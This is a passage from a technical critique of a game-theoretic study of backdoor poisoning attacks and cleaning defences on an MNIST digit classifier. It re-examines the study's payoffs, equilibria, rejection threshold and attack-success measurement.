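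This also happens in the published results. In some of the minimum-control games, the defender rejects the model at equilibrium. Kallas and colleagues count one such outcome as a win for the defender, because not deploying a poorly performing model prevents the attack. But the model performs poorly at least partly because the defender cleaned its inputs so aggressively. Any organisation could prevent backdoor attacks by running no classifiers at all, so prevention alone is a poor measure of the defender's success.

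Kallas and colleagues say that the defender wants high accuracy as well as a low ASR, but their formula doesn't reward high accuracy. Above the threshold, extra accuracy doesn't change the defender's payoff, and below it the defender gets the best possible payoff. If heavy cleaning left the model 86% accurate and light cleaning left it 97% accurate, a real defender would probably clean more lightly before giving up the model.

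A simple correction is to subtract an amount k from the defender's payoff when it ends up without a usable model. In the example, the defender's payoff from ruinous cleaning becomes −k, while the attacker still gets 0. In the original equilibrium, the attacker plays bold with probability 0.2, the defender cleans lightly with probability 0.4, and the defender loses 0.42 on average. If k is greater than 0.42, switching to ruinous cleaning makes the defender worse off. The attacker has no reason to change either, since the defender's probabilities haven't changed, so the original equilibrium survives. If k is less than 0.42, the defender prefers to ruin the model.

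The charge is on the same scale as the ASR, so k = 0.42 means that having no model is as bad as having one with an ASR of 42%. That value would be high for some systems and low for others. In the published games where the defender deploys the model, the attacker's equilibrium payoff is only around 0.1, so a much smaller charge might be enough to keep the model in use.

### The case for a zero-sum game

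Kallas and colleagues acknowledge that their game is a simplification, since both sides can lose at once, for instance when a defence degrades the whole system, or when an attack takes a lot of resources and only partly succeeds. They also mention energy use and the resources a defence requires as reasons for more complex models. They justify the zero-sum version by saying that it keeps the analysis manageable and gives later work a foundation to build on. They leave a bi-matrix game, in which each side has its own payoffs, for the future.

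Making the game zero-sum has a practical advantage, because a game whose payoffs don't cancel can have several equilibria that differ in how well each player does. Daskalakis gives the example of two friends choosing between football and the theatre, who will only go out if they pick the same thing. In one equilibrium the first friend gets 5 and the second gets 1, in another the payoffs are reversed, and in a third they randomize and get an average of 5/6 each. Such a game has no single value, and it isn't clear which equilibrium the players should expect.

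This argument supports the zero-sum assumption, but it does not justify assuming that the defender loses nothing by rejecting a model. The modeller could give the attacker k whenever the defender rejects the model. The payoffs would still sum to zero, and the same linear programme would solve the game. In the worked example, the original equilibrium would again hold for k above 0.42.

Rewarding the attacker for a rejection also has a drawback. An attacker who receives k for a useless model may ignore the backdoor and poison the data crudely enough to ruin the model. That behaviour fits a saboteur, but not the stealthy attacker Kallas and colleagues describe. To penalise the defender without rewarding the attacker, the modeller has to give the two sides separate payoffs, as *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) does by subtracting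 each player's own costs from their reward.

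## The minimum-control game: choosing trigger strength and cleaning strength

In the minimum-control game, the attacker picks only the two trigger strengths, Δ_tr and Δ_ts, and the defender picks only the cleaning strength, Δ_def.

### The experiments

Kallas and colleagues trained a network on the MNIST digits in batches of 64 images. The network has two convolutional layers, with 64 and 128 filters, each followed by a pooling layer that shrinks the image, then a layer of 256 neurons and an output layer with one neuron per digit. They set the upper limit of 0.5 on trigger strength by looking for the highest ASR the attack could reach when the images weren't cleaned.

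Their set-up description gives a poisoning ratio of 1 for this variant, but their results include games for all eleven ratios. They ran each ratio with three pairings of triggers. In two of them, the defender subtracts the same pattern the attacker uses, either a sinusoid or a ramp. In the third, the attacker uses a sinusoid and the defender subtracts a ramp. This makes 33 games, each with 2,744 payoffs.

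The test strength and the cleaning strength have no effect on training, so 14 trained networks would be enough to calculate all the payoffs in one game. But Kallas and colleagues write that they trained a network for every combination of settings. They do not mention training any network more than once.

### Results with the sinusoidal trigger

The attacker's highest payoff anywhere in the game is slightly above 0.14 at a poisoning ratio of 0.05, above 0.15 at 0.5 and above 0.16 at 1. Kallas and colleagues conclude that access to more training data helps the attacker. The gain is small compared with the effect the ratio can have on an undefended network. When Barni and colleagues attacked the digit 4 with a ramp, increasing the ratio from 0.2 to 0.4 raised the ASR from 23% to 69%, and below 0.2 their attacks weakened rapidly. The game's payoff cannot rise that much because the accuracy threshold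 caps it.

The attacker's best options all use the maximum test strength, 0.5, and other experiments support this choice. In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained networks on MNIST with sinusoidal triggers of various heights. A network trained with a height of 10, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, had an ASR of 13% when the test trigger had a height of 4, 95% at 10 and 99.8% at 20. But in the game, the attacker's payoff drops towards zero in large parts of the table once the cleaning strength reaches 0.3.

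At a ratio of 0.05, the attacker poisons about 306 of the 6,131 training images of the digit 3. The equilibrium is a single pair of choices, with the attacker playing Δ_tr = Δ_ts = 0.01 and the defender cleaning at 0.5. The average accuracy after cleaning is 81.2%, below the 90% threshold, so the defender rejects the model. Under the payoff formula, this is a complete success, and the value of the game is 0.

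At a ratio of 0.5, both players randomize.

| Attacker's choice (Δ_tr, Δ_ts) | Probability | Defender's choice (Δ_def) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.02, 0.01) | 0.9077 | 0.05 | 0.7207 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.0678 | 0.5 | 0.2686 |
| (0.3, 0.5) | 0.0244 | 0.4 | 0.0095 |
| (0.2, 0.5) | 0.0001 | 0.3 | 0.0012 |

The value is 0.1049, and the defender deploys the model. At ratios of 0.9 and 1, the defender rejects it again.

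### Why the defender mixes weak and strong cleaning

The attacker's dilemma explains this mixture. At a ratio of 0.5, a training strength of 0.5 gives the trigger a weight of 0.25 in the defender's estimate, while a strength of 0.02 gives it only 0.01. Strong cleaning therefore mainly damages the images when the trigger is faint, and weak cleaning leaves a bold trigger in place. The defender does not know which attack is coming, so each cleaning strength is sometimes wrong.

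We can estimate what is at stake from the published probabilities. Call the three options with a test strength of 0.5 the bold attack, which the attacker plays with a total probability of 0.0923, and call (0.02, 0.01) the subtle attack. Treat all cleaning at 0.3 or above as strong. Suppose also that the bold attack earns nothing against strong cleaning, as the large areas of near-zero payoffs suggest. At an equilibrium, all the options that a player uses must do equally well, and this determines the other three payoffs:

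bold attack against weak cleaning: 0.1049 / 0.7207 ≈ 0.146

subtle attack against strong cleaning: 0.1049 / 0.9077 ≈ 0.116

subtle attack against weak cleaning: (0.1049 − 0.0923 × 0.146) / 0.9077 ≈ 0.101

| | Weak cleaning | Strong cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle attack | 0.101 | 0.116 |
| Bold attack | 0.146 | 0 |

The 0.146 figure is plausible, since the highest payoff in this game is a little above 0.15. A defender who always cleaned weakly would lose 0.146 to the bold attack, and one who always cleaned strongly would lose 0.116 to the subtle one. Randomizing reduces the loss to 0.105. This lowers ASR by about one percentage point compared with always cleaning strongly, a small improvement for such an elaborate strategy.

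The payoff of exactly zero under strong cleaning almost certainly means that accuracy fell below the threshold and the defender rejected the model. If the cleaning had worked by restoring the images, the attacker would still have received a small payoff, because the network always mistakes a few digits for 3s.

Kallas had found a similar mixture in earlier work on sensor networks. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (Abrardo, Barni and colleagues, 2015) studies a centre that combines yes-or-no reports from 20 sensors, some of which an attacker controls. The attacker can push the centre towards wrong decisions by flipping every report from those sensors, but if the centre identifies them, it can flip the reports back. If the attacker flips half of the reports at random, they give the centre no useful information. With eight hostile sensors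 and ten reports from each, the attacker flips half of the reports with probability 0.921 and all of them with probability 0.079, and never chooses anything in between. With only four reports from each sensor, the centre has less chance of identifying the hostile ones, and the attacker flips all of the reports with probability 0.821. The attacker becomes more cautious as the defender learns more, as expected from the dilemma, but the backdoor games show no such steady trend.

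### The ramp trigger and the wrong trigger

The table gives the attacker's payoff at equilibrium for each of the 33 games. Kallas and colleagues print these values with a minus sign because they report the defender's payoff. A zero means the defender rejects the model.

| Poisoning ratio | Sinusoid | Ramp | Sinusoid, but defender subtracts ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1039 | 0.0989 | 0 |
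| 0.2 | 0.1062 | 0 | 0.1052 |
| 0.3 | 0.0978 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.1058 | 0.0936 | 0.1021 |
| 0.5 | 0.1049 | 0.1056 | 0.1047 |
| 0.6 | 0.0939 | 0.1013 | 0.0996 |
| 0.7 | 0.1043 | 0.0937 | 0.1012 |
| 0.8 | 0.1051 | 0.1002 | 0.1169 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1040 | 0.0943 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The defender rejects the model in 11 of the 33 games. In the other 22, the value stays between 0.094 and 0.117, whatever the trigger or the ratio. A value near 0.10 may or may not reflect a working backdoor.

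With the ramp at a ratio of 0.5, the attacker plays (0.5, 0.03) with probability 0.557 and (0.5, 0.5) with probability 0.443. The defender cleans at 0.4 with probability 0.422 and at 0.5 with probability 0.578. Kallas and colleagues describe the attacker as balancing a higher payoff against the risk of detection, but that trade-off does not explain this mixture. Both of the attacker's options use the same training strength, so the defender's estimate is equally good in both cases, and it is as good as it can be at this ratio.

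They also find that more of the attacker's options earn a high payoff with the ramp than with the sinusoid, although the highest payoff is slightly larger with the sinusoid. They explain this by saying that the ramp changes only half of the image, but by their formula it changes every column, though only faintly on the left.

At a ratio of 0.5, the value of the game when the defender subtracts the wrong pattern is 0.1047, practically the same as with the right pattern, although the defender ought to do worse. The attacker's most likely choice becomes (0.5, 0.06), with probability 0.64, and most of the remaining probability goes to (0.02, 0.05). According to the table of results, the defender cleans at a strength of 0.2 with probability 0.6155 and at 0.5 with probability 0.2756, but the accompanying text assigns the 0.6155 to a strength of 0.4.

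Kallas and colleagues conclude that the mismatch gives the attacker a slight advantage, but the equilibrium values do not support this. Compared with a defender who subtracts the sinusoid, the mistaken defender concedes less at six ratios, more at three and the same at two. The paper attributes the small effect to the similarity of the two triggers, but a smooth ramp has little in common with six waves of stripes. Noise in the estimate is a better explanation, at least for faint triggers, because the choice of pattern hardly matters if 99% of what the defender subtracts is noise.

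### Is the attacker hiding?

The attacker plays (0.01, 0.01) against a cleaning strength of 0.5 in all three games at a ratio of 0.05, and in the games with the ramp and with the mismatched triggers at a ratio of 1. Kallas and colleagues interpret this as stealth. They say the attacker keeps the trigger faint at the low ratio so that the defender will estimate it badly, and at the high ratio to avoid setting off the defender's countermeasures, although the defender is already cleaning as strongly as the grid allows.

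The payoffs do not support this interpretation. The attacker's payoff is never negative, so a value of 0 means that all 196 of the attacker's options have a payoff of 0 against a cleaning strength of 0.5. Both attacks also had a payoff of 0 against ruinous cleaning in the worked example. An attacker who blends in the trigger at 50% strength does as well as one who uses 1%.

Any of these attacks would therefore form an equilibrium with that cleaning strength, and the reported one is the first on the grid. A program that checks the options in order and keeps the first among ties would return it every time. Kallas and colleagues do not say how their solver breaks ties, but this would explain why the same answer appears at both ends of the range of ratios. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) warns that linear-programming algorithms find an equilibrium without revealing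 the structure of its strategies.

A sensible attacker might break the tie by considering what happens if the defender mistakenly cleans too weakly. The options with a test strength of 0.5 would then have the highest payoff, so this attacker would choose a strong trigger.

The reported trigger would be hard for the defender to find, but it is probably also too faint to create a backdoor. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with sinusoids of height 4 or 6 did not learn the trigger. The ASR stayed at about 10% however strong the test trigger was, roughly the same as for a network without a backdoor. The reported trigger's blending weight of 0.01 corresponds to a height of at most 2.6 on the same scale.

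A value of 0 is the best result the defender can get under the formula of Kallas and colleagues, although they describe it as a contest in which neither side gains an advantage.

Several of the equilibria are at or near extremes, although Kallas said in the 2025 keynote that both sides avoid extremes at equilibrium and that middle-ground tactics win. In the games that end at (0.01, 0.01) and 0.5, the attacker's settings are the lowest on the grid and the defender's is the highest. With the ramp at a ratio of 0.5, the attacker always trains at maximum strength. In the mixed equilibrium for the sinusoid, the average settings are moderate, but the players mostly choose settings near the two ends of the range.

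### How chance may decide which models pass

The rejections in the table follow no clear pattern. With the ramp, the defender accepts the model at a ratio of 0.1, rejects it at 0.2 and 0.3, and accepts it again at 0.4. With the sinusoid, the defender rejects the model at 0.9 and 1. Kallas and colleagues say this happens because more poisoning improves the defender's estimate, so the defender cleans more strongly. But a better estimate contains less noise, which should make strong cleaning less harmful to accuracy.

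Barni and colleagues suggest a different problem with high ratios. If too many images of the target class carry the trigger, the network may rely on it and fail to learn what the class looks like. For example, if every 3 in the training set carries a strong trigger, the network could misclassify ordinary 3s. This may contribute to the rejections at a ratio of 1, but it cannot explain those at 0.2 and 0.3.

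Chance is a likelier explanation for those, judging by two sinusoid games. At a ratio of 0.05, the network trained with Δ_tr = 0.01 has an average accuracy of 81.2% after cleaning at 0.5. At a ratio of 0.5, the network trained with Δ_tr = 0.02 must have kept its accuracy above 90% under the same cleaning, because otherwise the subtle attack would earn nothing there, and the bold attack, which the attacker plays only 9% of the time, could not produce a value of 0.1049 alone. In both games, the defender's estimate is at least 99% noise and the test trigger is equally faint, so the networks evidently differ in how well they tolerate noise. Random variation between training runs could easily cause this.

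A single tolerant network can change the outcome of the game, because the value is 0 only if every attack fails against the same cleaning strength. If one option keeps the accuracy above 90%, the attacker can use it to earn about 0.1 against that cleaning strength. Some reported averages are very close to this threshold: 90.05% for the ramp at a ratio of 0.1, and 90.1% for the mismatched triggers at 0.9. Other results look erratic. With the ramp at a ratio of 0.3, the network correctly classifies only 7.8% of the cleaned benign images, which is worse than guessing, but 74.7% of the cleaned triggered ones.

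Abrardo and colleagues ran 50,000 simulated trials to estimate the payoffs in their sensor game. Training a neural network takes far longer than simulating a few sensor reports, but even five or ten runs per setting would show which of the 11 rejections are not just due to random variation in training.

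## The intermediate- and maximum-control games: adding the poisoning ratio and selective cleaning

In the intermediate-control game, the attacker chooses the poisoning ratio as well as the two trigger strengths. The defender still chooses one cleaning strength and applies it to every image.

### When the attacker picks the ratio

In a third of the minimum-control games, a single cleaning strength ruined every model, which can't happen when the attacker can choose the poisoning ratio. With the sinusoid, the game's value was above 0 at eight of the eleven ratios, and the attacker can avoid the other three. No cleaning strength reduces the payoff of all 2,156 attacks to 0, neither player has a dominant strategy, and both randomize.

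Kallas and colleagues report this equilibrium for the sinusoid, with a value of 0.1078:

| Attacker's choice (α_tr, Δ_tr, Δ_ts) | Probability | Defender's choice (Δ_def) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.05) | 0.8504 | 0.04 | 0.3914 |
| (0.3, 0.4, 0.5) | 0.1225 | 0.06 | 0.3329 |
| (0.9, 0.09, 0.5) | 0.0144 | 0.5 | 0.2627 |
| (0.9, 0.09, 0.3) | 0.0127 | 0.3 | 0.0116 |
| | | 0.4 | 0.0014 |

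The pattern resembles the mixed equilibrium of the minimum-control game. The attacker usually uses a faint trigger at test time and occasionally a strong one, while the defender usually cleans weakly and occasionally as strongly as the grid allows. The most likely attack adds the trigger to a fifth of the 3s at strength 0.2, which gives the trigger a weight of only 0.04 in the defender's estimate.

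The cleaning strengths may be low because the attack is already weak, though Kallas and colleagues take them as a sign that even minimal cleaning can neutralize it under some conditions. The most likely attack trains the network on a trigger four times as strong as the one used at test time. Lin and colleagues found that networks trained on a strong trigger tend to overfit to it and respond poorly to weaker versions. On handwritten digits, the ASR can fall to about 10%, roughly the same as for a network without a backdoor.

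With the ramp, the attacker plays (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) with probability 0.7529, (0.8, 0.4, 0.5) with probability 0.1805, and (0.05, 0.05, 0.02) with the remaining probability. The defender cleans at 0.4 with probability 0.7595 and at 0.5 with probability 0.1815. The value of the game is 0.1059.

When the attacker uses a sinusoid and the defender subtracts a ramp, the game's value rises to 0.1193. The attacker plays (0.8, 0.5, 0.4) with probability 0.8652, and the defender cleans at 0.3 with probability 0.4984, at 0.4 with probability 0.31, and at 0.5 with probability 0.1916.

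### When the defender can leave images uncleaned

In the maximum-control game, the defender also chooses the cleaning coverage, α_def. The values are 0.0636 for the sinusoid, 0.0966 for the ramp and 0.0953 for the wrong trigger.

In all three equilibria, every cleaning option listed for the defender has a strength of 0.5, and only the coverage varies. These are the probabilities in the two games where the defender subtracts the right pattern:

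| Cleaning coverage | Sinusoid | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0334 | 0.0178 |
| 0.1 | 0.1097 | 0.1636 |
| 0.2 | 0.0484 | 0.2990 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3447 |
| 0.4 | 0.0167 | 0.0249 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.0356 |
| 0.6 | 0.1001 | 0.0081 |
| 0.7 | 0.1307 | 0.0924 |
| 0.8 | 0.2439 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2013 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1158 | 0.0139 |

On average, the defender cleans about 67% of images in the sinusoid game and 29% in the ramp game. In the wrong-trigger game, the published probabilities add up to only 0.63, so the table must omit at least one of the defender's options. Kallas and colleagues identify full coverage as the most likely choice in that game, with a probability of 0.2111, but an omitted option could be more likely.

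The rejection threshold may explain why a defender would clean some images as strongly as possible and leave others alone, even though it picks them at random. Accuracy at partial coverage is a weighted average of the accuracy with and without cleaning, so the defender can adjust accuracy by changing the coverage.

In an invented example, one model's trigger is too faint to work, and cleaning lowers the model's average accuracy over both test sets from 98% to 80%. At coverage c its accuracy is 0.98 − 0.18c, which is below 0.9 when c is at least 0.5. A second model has a working backdoor, so without cleaning it misclassifies most triggered images and its average accuracy is 55%. Cleaning raises this to 92%. At coverage c its accuracy is 0.55 + 0.37c, which exceeds 0.9 only at full coverage. Any coverage from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore gets both models rejected, and the attacker earns nothing from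 either.

With the second model, the payoff formula lets the defender win by leaving enough of a working backdoor in place to spoil the accuracy score, although nobody would recommend this in practice. This incentive may explain why the defender in the sinusoid game chooses a coverage between 0.6 and 0.9 about two thirds of the time.

Random coverage also has a practical weakness against repeated attempts, which a one-shot game leaves out. At a coverage of 0.8, one triggered image in five reaches the model uncleaned, so an attacker who can submit the same image ten times has an 89% chance of getting it through at least once.

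### Why the attacker trains with strong triggers

In the maximum-control games, the attacker's choices don't suggest that it is hiding from the defender. With the sinusoid, the attacker has a total probability of 0.79 of poisoning 70% or 80% of the target class at a strength of 0.4 or 0.5. This gives the trigger a weight of 0.32 to 0.40 in the defender's estimate, not far from the maximum of 0.5. With the ramp, the weight is always between 0.25 and 0.35.

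The test trigger, however, is often very faint. None of the 27 attacks listed for the three games has a test strength (Δ_ts) above its training strength (Δ_tr), whereas a low Δ_tr and a high Δ_ts would keep the defender's estimate poor.

The cleaning formula suggests a reason. At a cleaning strength of 0.5, a triggered image becomes

x_cl = 2(1 − Δ_ts) · x + 2Δ_ts · x_t − x̂_t

where the estimate x̂_t contains noise with a weight of 1 − α_tr · Δ_tr. If the attacker barely poisons the data, the noise has a weight of almost 1. At a ratio of 0.7 and a training strength of 0.5, the weight falls to 0.65. The attacker has helped the defender to a better estimate, but has also protected the model from the damage that a bad estimate would do, and so from rejection.

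A faint test trigger helps in the same way. At Δ_ts = 0.06, the original digit has a weight of 1.88 in the cleaned image, compared with 1 at Δ_ts = 0.5. The digit therefore stands out more from the noise, and the network is more likely to classify it correctly. That raises average accuracy and makes rejection less likely, whether or not the trigger still works.

The attacker mixes three or four attacks in the intermediate-control games and at least nine in the maximum-control ones. Kallas and colleagues describe the attacker's strategies as growing more sophisticated from one variant to the next, but one would expect longer mixtures from the larger table alone. The defender's options rise from 14 to 154, which raises the number of attacks that the attacker may need to mix.

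### Checking the values against each other

A player can always ignore extra options, so adding them cannot leave that player worse off. The intermediate-control game lets the attacker choose the ratio, so its value is at least as high as the minimum-control value at any fixed ratio. The maximum-control game also lets the defender choose the coverage, so its value cannot exceed the intermediate-control value.

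| Trigger | Best minimum-control value (ratio) | Intermediate control | Maximum control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoid | 0.1062 (0.2) | 0.1078 | 0.0636 |
| Ramp | 0.1056 (0.5) | 0.1059 | 0.0966 |
| Sinusoid, but defender subtracts ramp | 0.1169 (0.8) | 0.1193 | 0.0953 |

All six comparisons give the expected result. In each intermediate-control game, the attacker's most likely choice also uses the poisoning ratio that had the highest value in the minimum-control games.

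The reported values fail a stricter test, however. In the wrong-trigger game with intermediate control, all three options in the attacker's mixture use a ratio of 0.8. The attacker could play the same mixture in the minimum-control game at that ratio, where the defender has the same 14 replies. It would guarantee 0.1193 there too, but the reported value is 0.1169. A zero-sum game has only one value, so unless one of the numbers is a misprint, the two games used different payoffs.

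The difference of 0.0024 probably comes from retraining, since Kallas and colleagues trained new networks for each game, and the noise in the defender's estimate is also random. If so, solving the same game twice can change the result by 0.0024, and none of the gains from choosing the ratio (0.0016, 0.0003 and 0.0024) is larger than that.

This is a familiar problem with games whose payoffs come from simulation. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of such games, writes their symbols with a hat as a reminder that their payoffs may differ from the true ones. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) shows that if no payoff is wrong by more than ε, neither player can gain more than 2ε in the true game by deviating from the computed equilibrium.

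The guarantee is of little use here, because a model that falls below the rejection threshold changes a payoff by about 0.1. With ε at 0.1, the guarantee allows a gain of 0.2, more than the highest payoff reported for the minimum-control games.

*Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) uses the accuracy of the simulated payoffs to bound the same possible gain, which it calls exploitability. Applying such a bound would require estimating how much each payoff varies between training runs.

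In the 2025 keynote, Kallas said that the model clarifies when extra investment in attack or defence changes the game. Control over the ratio is worth about 0.1 to an attacker who would otherwise be stuck with a ratio where the defender rejects every model, but almost nothing to an attacker who already has a good ratio. Control over coverage lowers the value by 0.0093 with the ramp, by 0.0240 with the wrong trigger and by 0.0442 with the sinusoid. The sinusoid result is by far the largest change and needs a closer look.

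### What the value of 0.0636 means

Kallas and colleagues conclude from the sinusoid game that the defence remains effective and the attack has only limited success. But the average ASR at this equilibrium is 0.10775, close to the ASR in the other games. The game's value is lower because the attacker receives nothing when the defender rejects the model.

If the ASR is about the same for every pair of choices, the defender deploys the model with probability 0.0636 / 0.10775 ≈ 0.59 and rejects it about two fifths of the time. If rejected models have a higher ASR than deployed ones, the rejection rate is lower. It would be about 22% if the rejected models had an ASR of 0.2.

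The accuracy figures support this. The model is 90.34% accurate on cleaned benign images and 88.64% accurate on cleaned triggered ones, an average of 89.5%, which is below the 90% threshold. The threshold applies to each pair of choices separately, so some models pass and others fail. If it applied to the overall average, the value would be 0.

By the same estimate, the defender rejects about 7% of models in the sinusoid game with intermediate control, 6% in the wrong-trigger game with maximum control and less than 1% in the ramp game with maximum control. Selective cleaning therefore seems to help against the sinusoid mainly because the defender rejects more models. When the defender deploys a model, the estimated ASR is still about 11%.

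Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad it is for the defender to have no model. Suppose again that a rejection gives the defender a loss of k. If the players' choices stay the same, the defender loses about 0.0636 + 0.41k in the maximum-control game and 0.1078 + 0.07k in the intermediate-control game. These are equal at k ≈ 0.13, so the outcome with selective cleaning is worse if the defender would rather accept a 13% ASR than lose the model, as most organisations that need a classifier would.

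The ramp game shows a more ordinary trade-off. From intermediate to maximum control, the average ASR falls from 11.1% to 9.7% and the average accuracy from 94.2% to 91.6%, so the defender loses almost two percentage points of accuracy for each point of reduction in ASR.

### The cost of guessing the wrong trigger

In the keynote, Kallas warned that a defence fails if the defender guesses the wrong threat model. The intermediate-control game gives this some support, since the value is 0.1193 when the defender subtracts a ramp from a sinusoidal attack and 0.1078 when it subtracts a sinusoid. But the difference is little more than one percentage point of ASR.

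With maximum control, the difference looks larger, at 0.0953 against 0.0636. The defender's payoff is worse with the wrong trigger, mostly because the model is rejected less often and so stays in use more. The average ASR is slightly lower with the wrong trigger, at 10.2% instead of 10.8%. Kallas and colleagues report that the mismatch compromises accuracy, which drops to 93.5% on benign images and 89.6% on triggered ones, but both figures are higher than the 90.3% and 88.6% in the sinusoid game with the right trigger.

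A defender who correctly subtracts a ramp from a ramp attack does no better, with a value of 0.0966. The attacker's type of trigger seems to matter about as much as whether the defender has identified it.

These games test only a mild mistake, because both patterns cover the whole image and the attacker blends them in the same way. A warping attack such as WaNet would test the warning better, because subtracting a pattern could not reverse it at all.

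### Should the players hold back?

Kallas and colleagues conclude that using one's full capacity is suboptimal for both sides. Their abstract is more careful and says only that it is not always optimal. This table shows how often the players use the grid's maximum strength of 0.5 in the six equilibria:

| Game | Attacker trains at 0.5 | Defender cleans at 0.5 | Defender cleans every image at 0.5 |
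|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate, sinusoid | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Intermediate, ramp | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Intermediate, wrong trigger | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Maximum, sinusoid | 0.78 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Maximum, ramp | 0.70 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Maximum, wrong trigger | at least 0.94 | every listed option | at least 0.21 |

The sinusoid game with intermediate control fits the lesson best. The attacker never trains at full strength, and the defender cleans weakly about three quarters of the time. In the other two intermediate-control games, the defender also holds back more than half the time, but the attacker usually trains at full strength.

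The attacker does hold back in other ways. None of the listed attacks in the six games poisons the whole target class, and the attacker puts most of the probability on test strengths below 0.5. The lesson for attackers is sound if it means they should not push every setting to its limit at once.

In the maximum-control games, the lesson for the defender fails for cleaning strength but holds for coverage. The defender always cleans at 0.5 but seldom cleans every image. Full power, which means cleaning every image at 0.5, is still part of the defender's mixture in all six games, so it is as good a reply to the attacker's mixture as any other option the defender uses. It is a mistake only if the defender always does it and the attacker can exploit that.

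The limit of 0.5 is somewhat arbitrary. Kallas and colleagues chose it to suit the attacker's trigger, then used the same list of values for the defender, although 0.5 is not a natural maximum for cleaning. When every option in a solution lies at the edge of the grid, the best choice may lie beyond it. Letting the defender clean at strengths of 0.6 to 0.9 could not raise the value of the game, and it could lower it further by causing more models to be rejected.

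## What the equilibrium payoffs measure, and how real backdoors behave

In the minimum-control games, the attacker's payoff is close to 0.10 wherever the defender deploys the model. Most of this payoff seems to have nothing to do with the backdoor, judging by the tables in the paper, though Kallas and colleagues treat such figures as real attack success, calling an ASR of 0.109 "notable" and one of 0.116 "modest".

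### A floor of about 0.10

In the minimum-control game with the sinusoid at a poisoning ratio of 0.1, the ASR on the cleaned benign images is 0.105, but that figure must include real 3s that the model classified correctly. The model classifies 96.8% of the same images correctly, so it misclassifies at most 320 of MNIST's 10,000 test digits. Even if all 320 were other digits mistaken for 3s, an ASR that excluded real 3s would be only 0.036 (320 of 8,990). The test set contains 1,010 real 3s, or 10.1% of the total, which accounts for nearly all of the reported ASR.

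The same argument applies to the triggered images, where the ASR is 0.109 and the accuracy is 96.0%. This conclusion is an inference from the published tables, and it conflicts with the paper's formula, which computes the ASR only on test images from classes other than the target.

A flawless classifier with no backdoor would assign 10.1% of both test sets to class 3 and give the attacker a payoff of 0.101. The attacker gets less than that in 8 of the 22 minimum-control games where the defender deploys the model. This can happen because noise from the cleaning makes the model miss some real 3s, or because some pairs of choices in a mixed equilibrium end in rejection.

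### Success rates without the real 3s

The tables contain enough information to estimate how often the trigger images of other digits end up as 3s. Let F be the number of other digits that the model calls 3, and M the number of real 3s that it misses. In the game above, the model assigns 1,090 triggered images to class 3, so

1,010 − M + F = 1,090, and therefore F − M = 80.

It makes 400 errors in total, so F + M is at most 400. F must then be between 80 and 240, which is 0.9% to 2.7% of the 8,990 other digits. The table applies the same calculation to several games. The published figures and the results are both averages over the players' random choices.

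| Game | Reported ASR, triggered images | Accuracy, triggered images | Success rate without real 3s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum control, sinusoid, ratio 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.960 | 0.9–2.7% |
| Minimum control, sinusoid, ratio 0.5 | 0.115 | 0.957 | 1.6–3.2% |
| Minimum control, ramp, ratio 0.5 | 0.113 | 0.934 | 1.3–4.3% |
| Minimum control, wrong trigger, ratio 0.8 | 0.134 | 0.910 | 3.7–6.8% |
| Intermediate control, wrong trigger | 0.140 | 0.915 | 4.3–6.9% |

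The last game has the highest value of all the games Kallas and colleagues solved. The success rate cannot exceed 7% in any of the 22 minimum-control games with a deployed model. Some of the mistakes counted as successes would also happen without a trigger. In the first game, the model misclassifies between 0.4% and 2.0% of the other benign digits as 3s, so the trigger may add almost nothing.

### How the floor changes the players' choices

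The floor changes the equilibrium strategies because the attacker receives it only when the defender accepts the model. Adding the same amount to every payoff would leave the strategies unchanged. A defender who removes the backdoor perfectly still loses 0.101, while one who ruins the model loses nothing.

The sinusoid game at a ratio of 0.5 shows how much this can matter. The payoffs estimated earlier from its equilibrium were 0.101 and 0.116 for the subtle attack against weak and strong cleaning, and 0.146 and 0 for the bold attack. The subtle attack, which the attacker plays 91% of the time, earns exactly what an unpoisoned classifier would yield against weak cleaning. Subtracting 0.101 wherever the defender accepts the model gives:

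| | Weak cleaning | Strong cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle attack | 0 | 0.015 |
| Bold attack | 0.045 | 0 |

The attacker now plays the bold attack with probability 0.25 instead of 0.09. The defender cleans weakly with probability 0.25 instead of 0.72, and the value of the game falls from 0.105 to about 0.011. These numbers are rough, since small errors in the estimated payoffs would shift them, but the advice to the defender has nearly reversed.

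The measurement is easy to correct. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) define attack success as the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class, minus the share that truly belongs there. They score a defence by clean accuracy minus attack success. They point out that a defender can always remove a backdoor by resetting the model's weights, but this also makes the model useless. A reset would score very poorly on their measure, whereas the 2024 payoff formula rewards it.

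### A weak backdoor, even under light cleaning

The largest payoffs that Kallas and colleagues report in their minimum-control tables for the sinusoid are about 0.14, 0.15 and 0.16, depending on the poisoning ratio. The payoff averages the ASR on the benign and triggered images, so if the benign images contribute only the floor, a payoff of 0.16 requires an ASR of about 0.22 on the triggered images. Excluding the real 3s, the success rate is 13% for a payoff of 0.16 and about 9% for a payoff of 0.14.

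Any backdoor much stronger than this gets a payoff of zero because of the rejection threshold. Even if the model makes no mistakes on benign images, an average accuracy above 90% allows fewer than 2,000 errors on the triggered ones, so the attack can succeed on at most 22% of the other digits. Some of the zeros in the tables may therefore come from backdoors that worked. Kallas and colleagues attribute the zeros at ratios of 0.9 and above in the intermediate-control game to the attack becoming obvious to the defender, but a successful backdoor could produce the same payoff.

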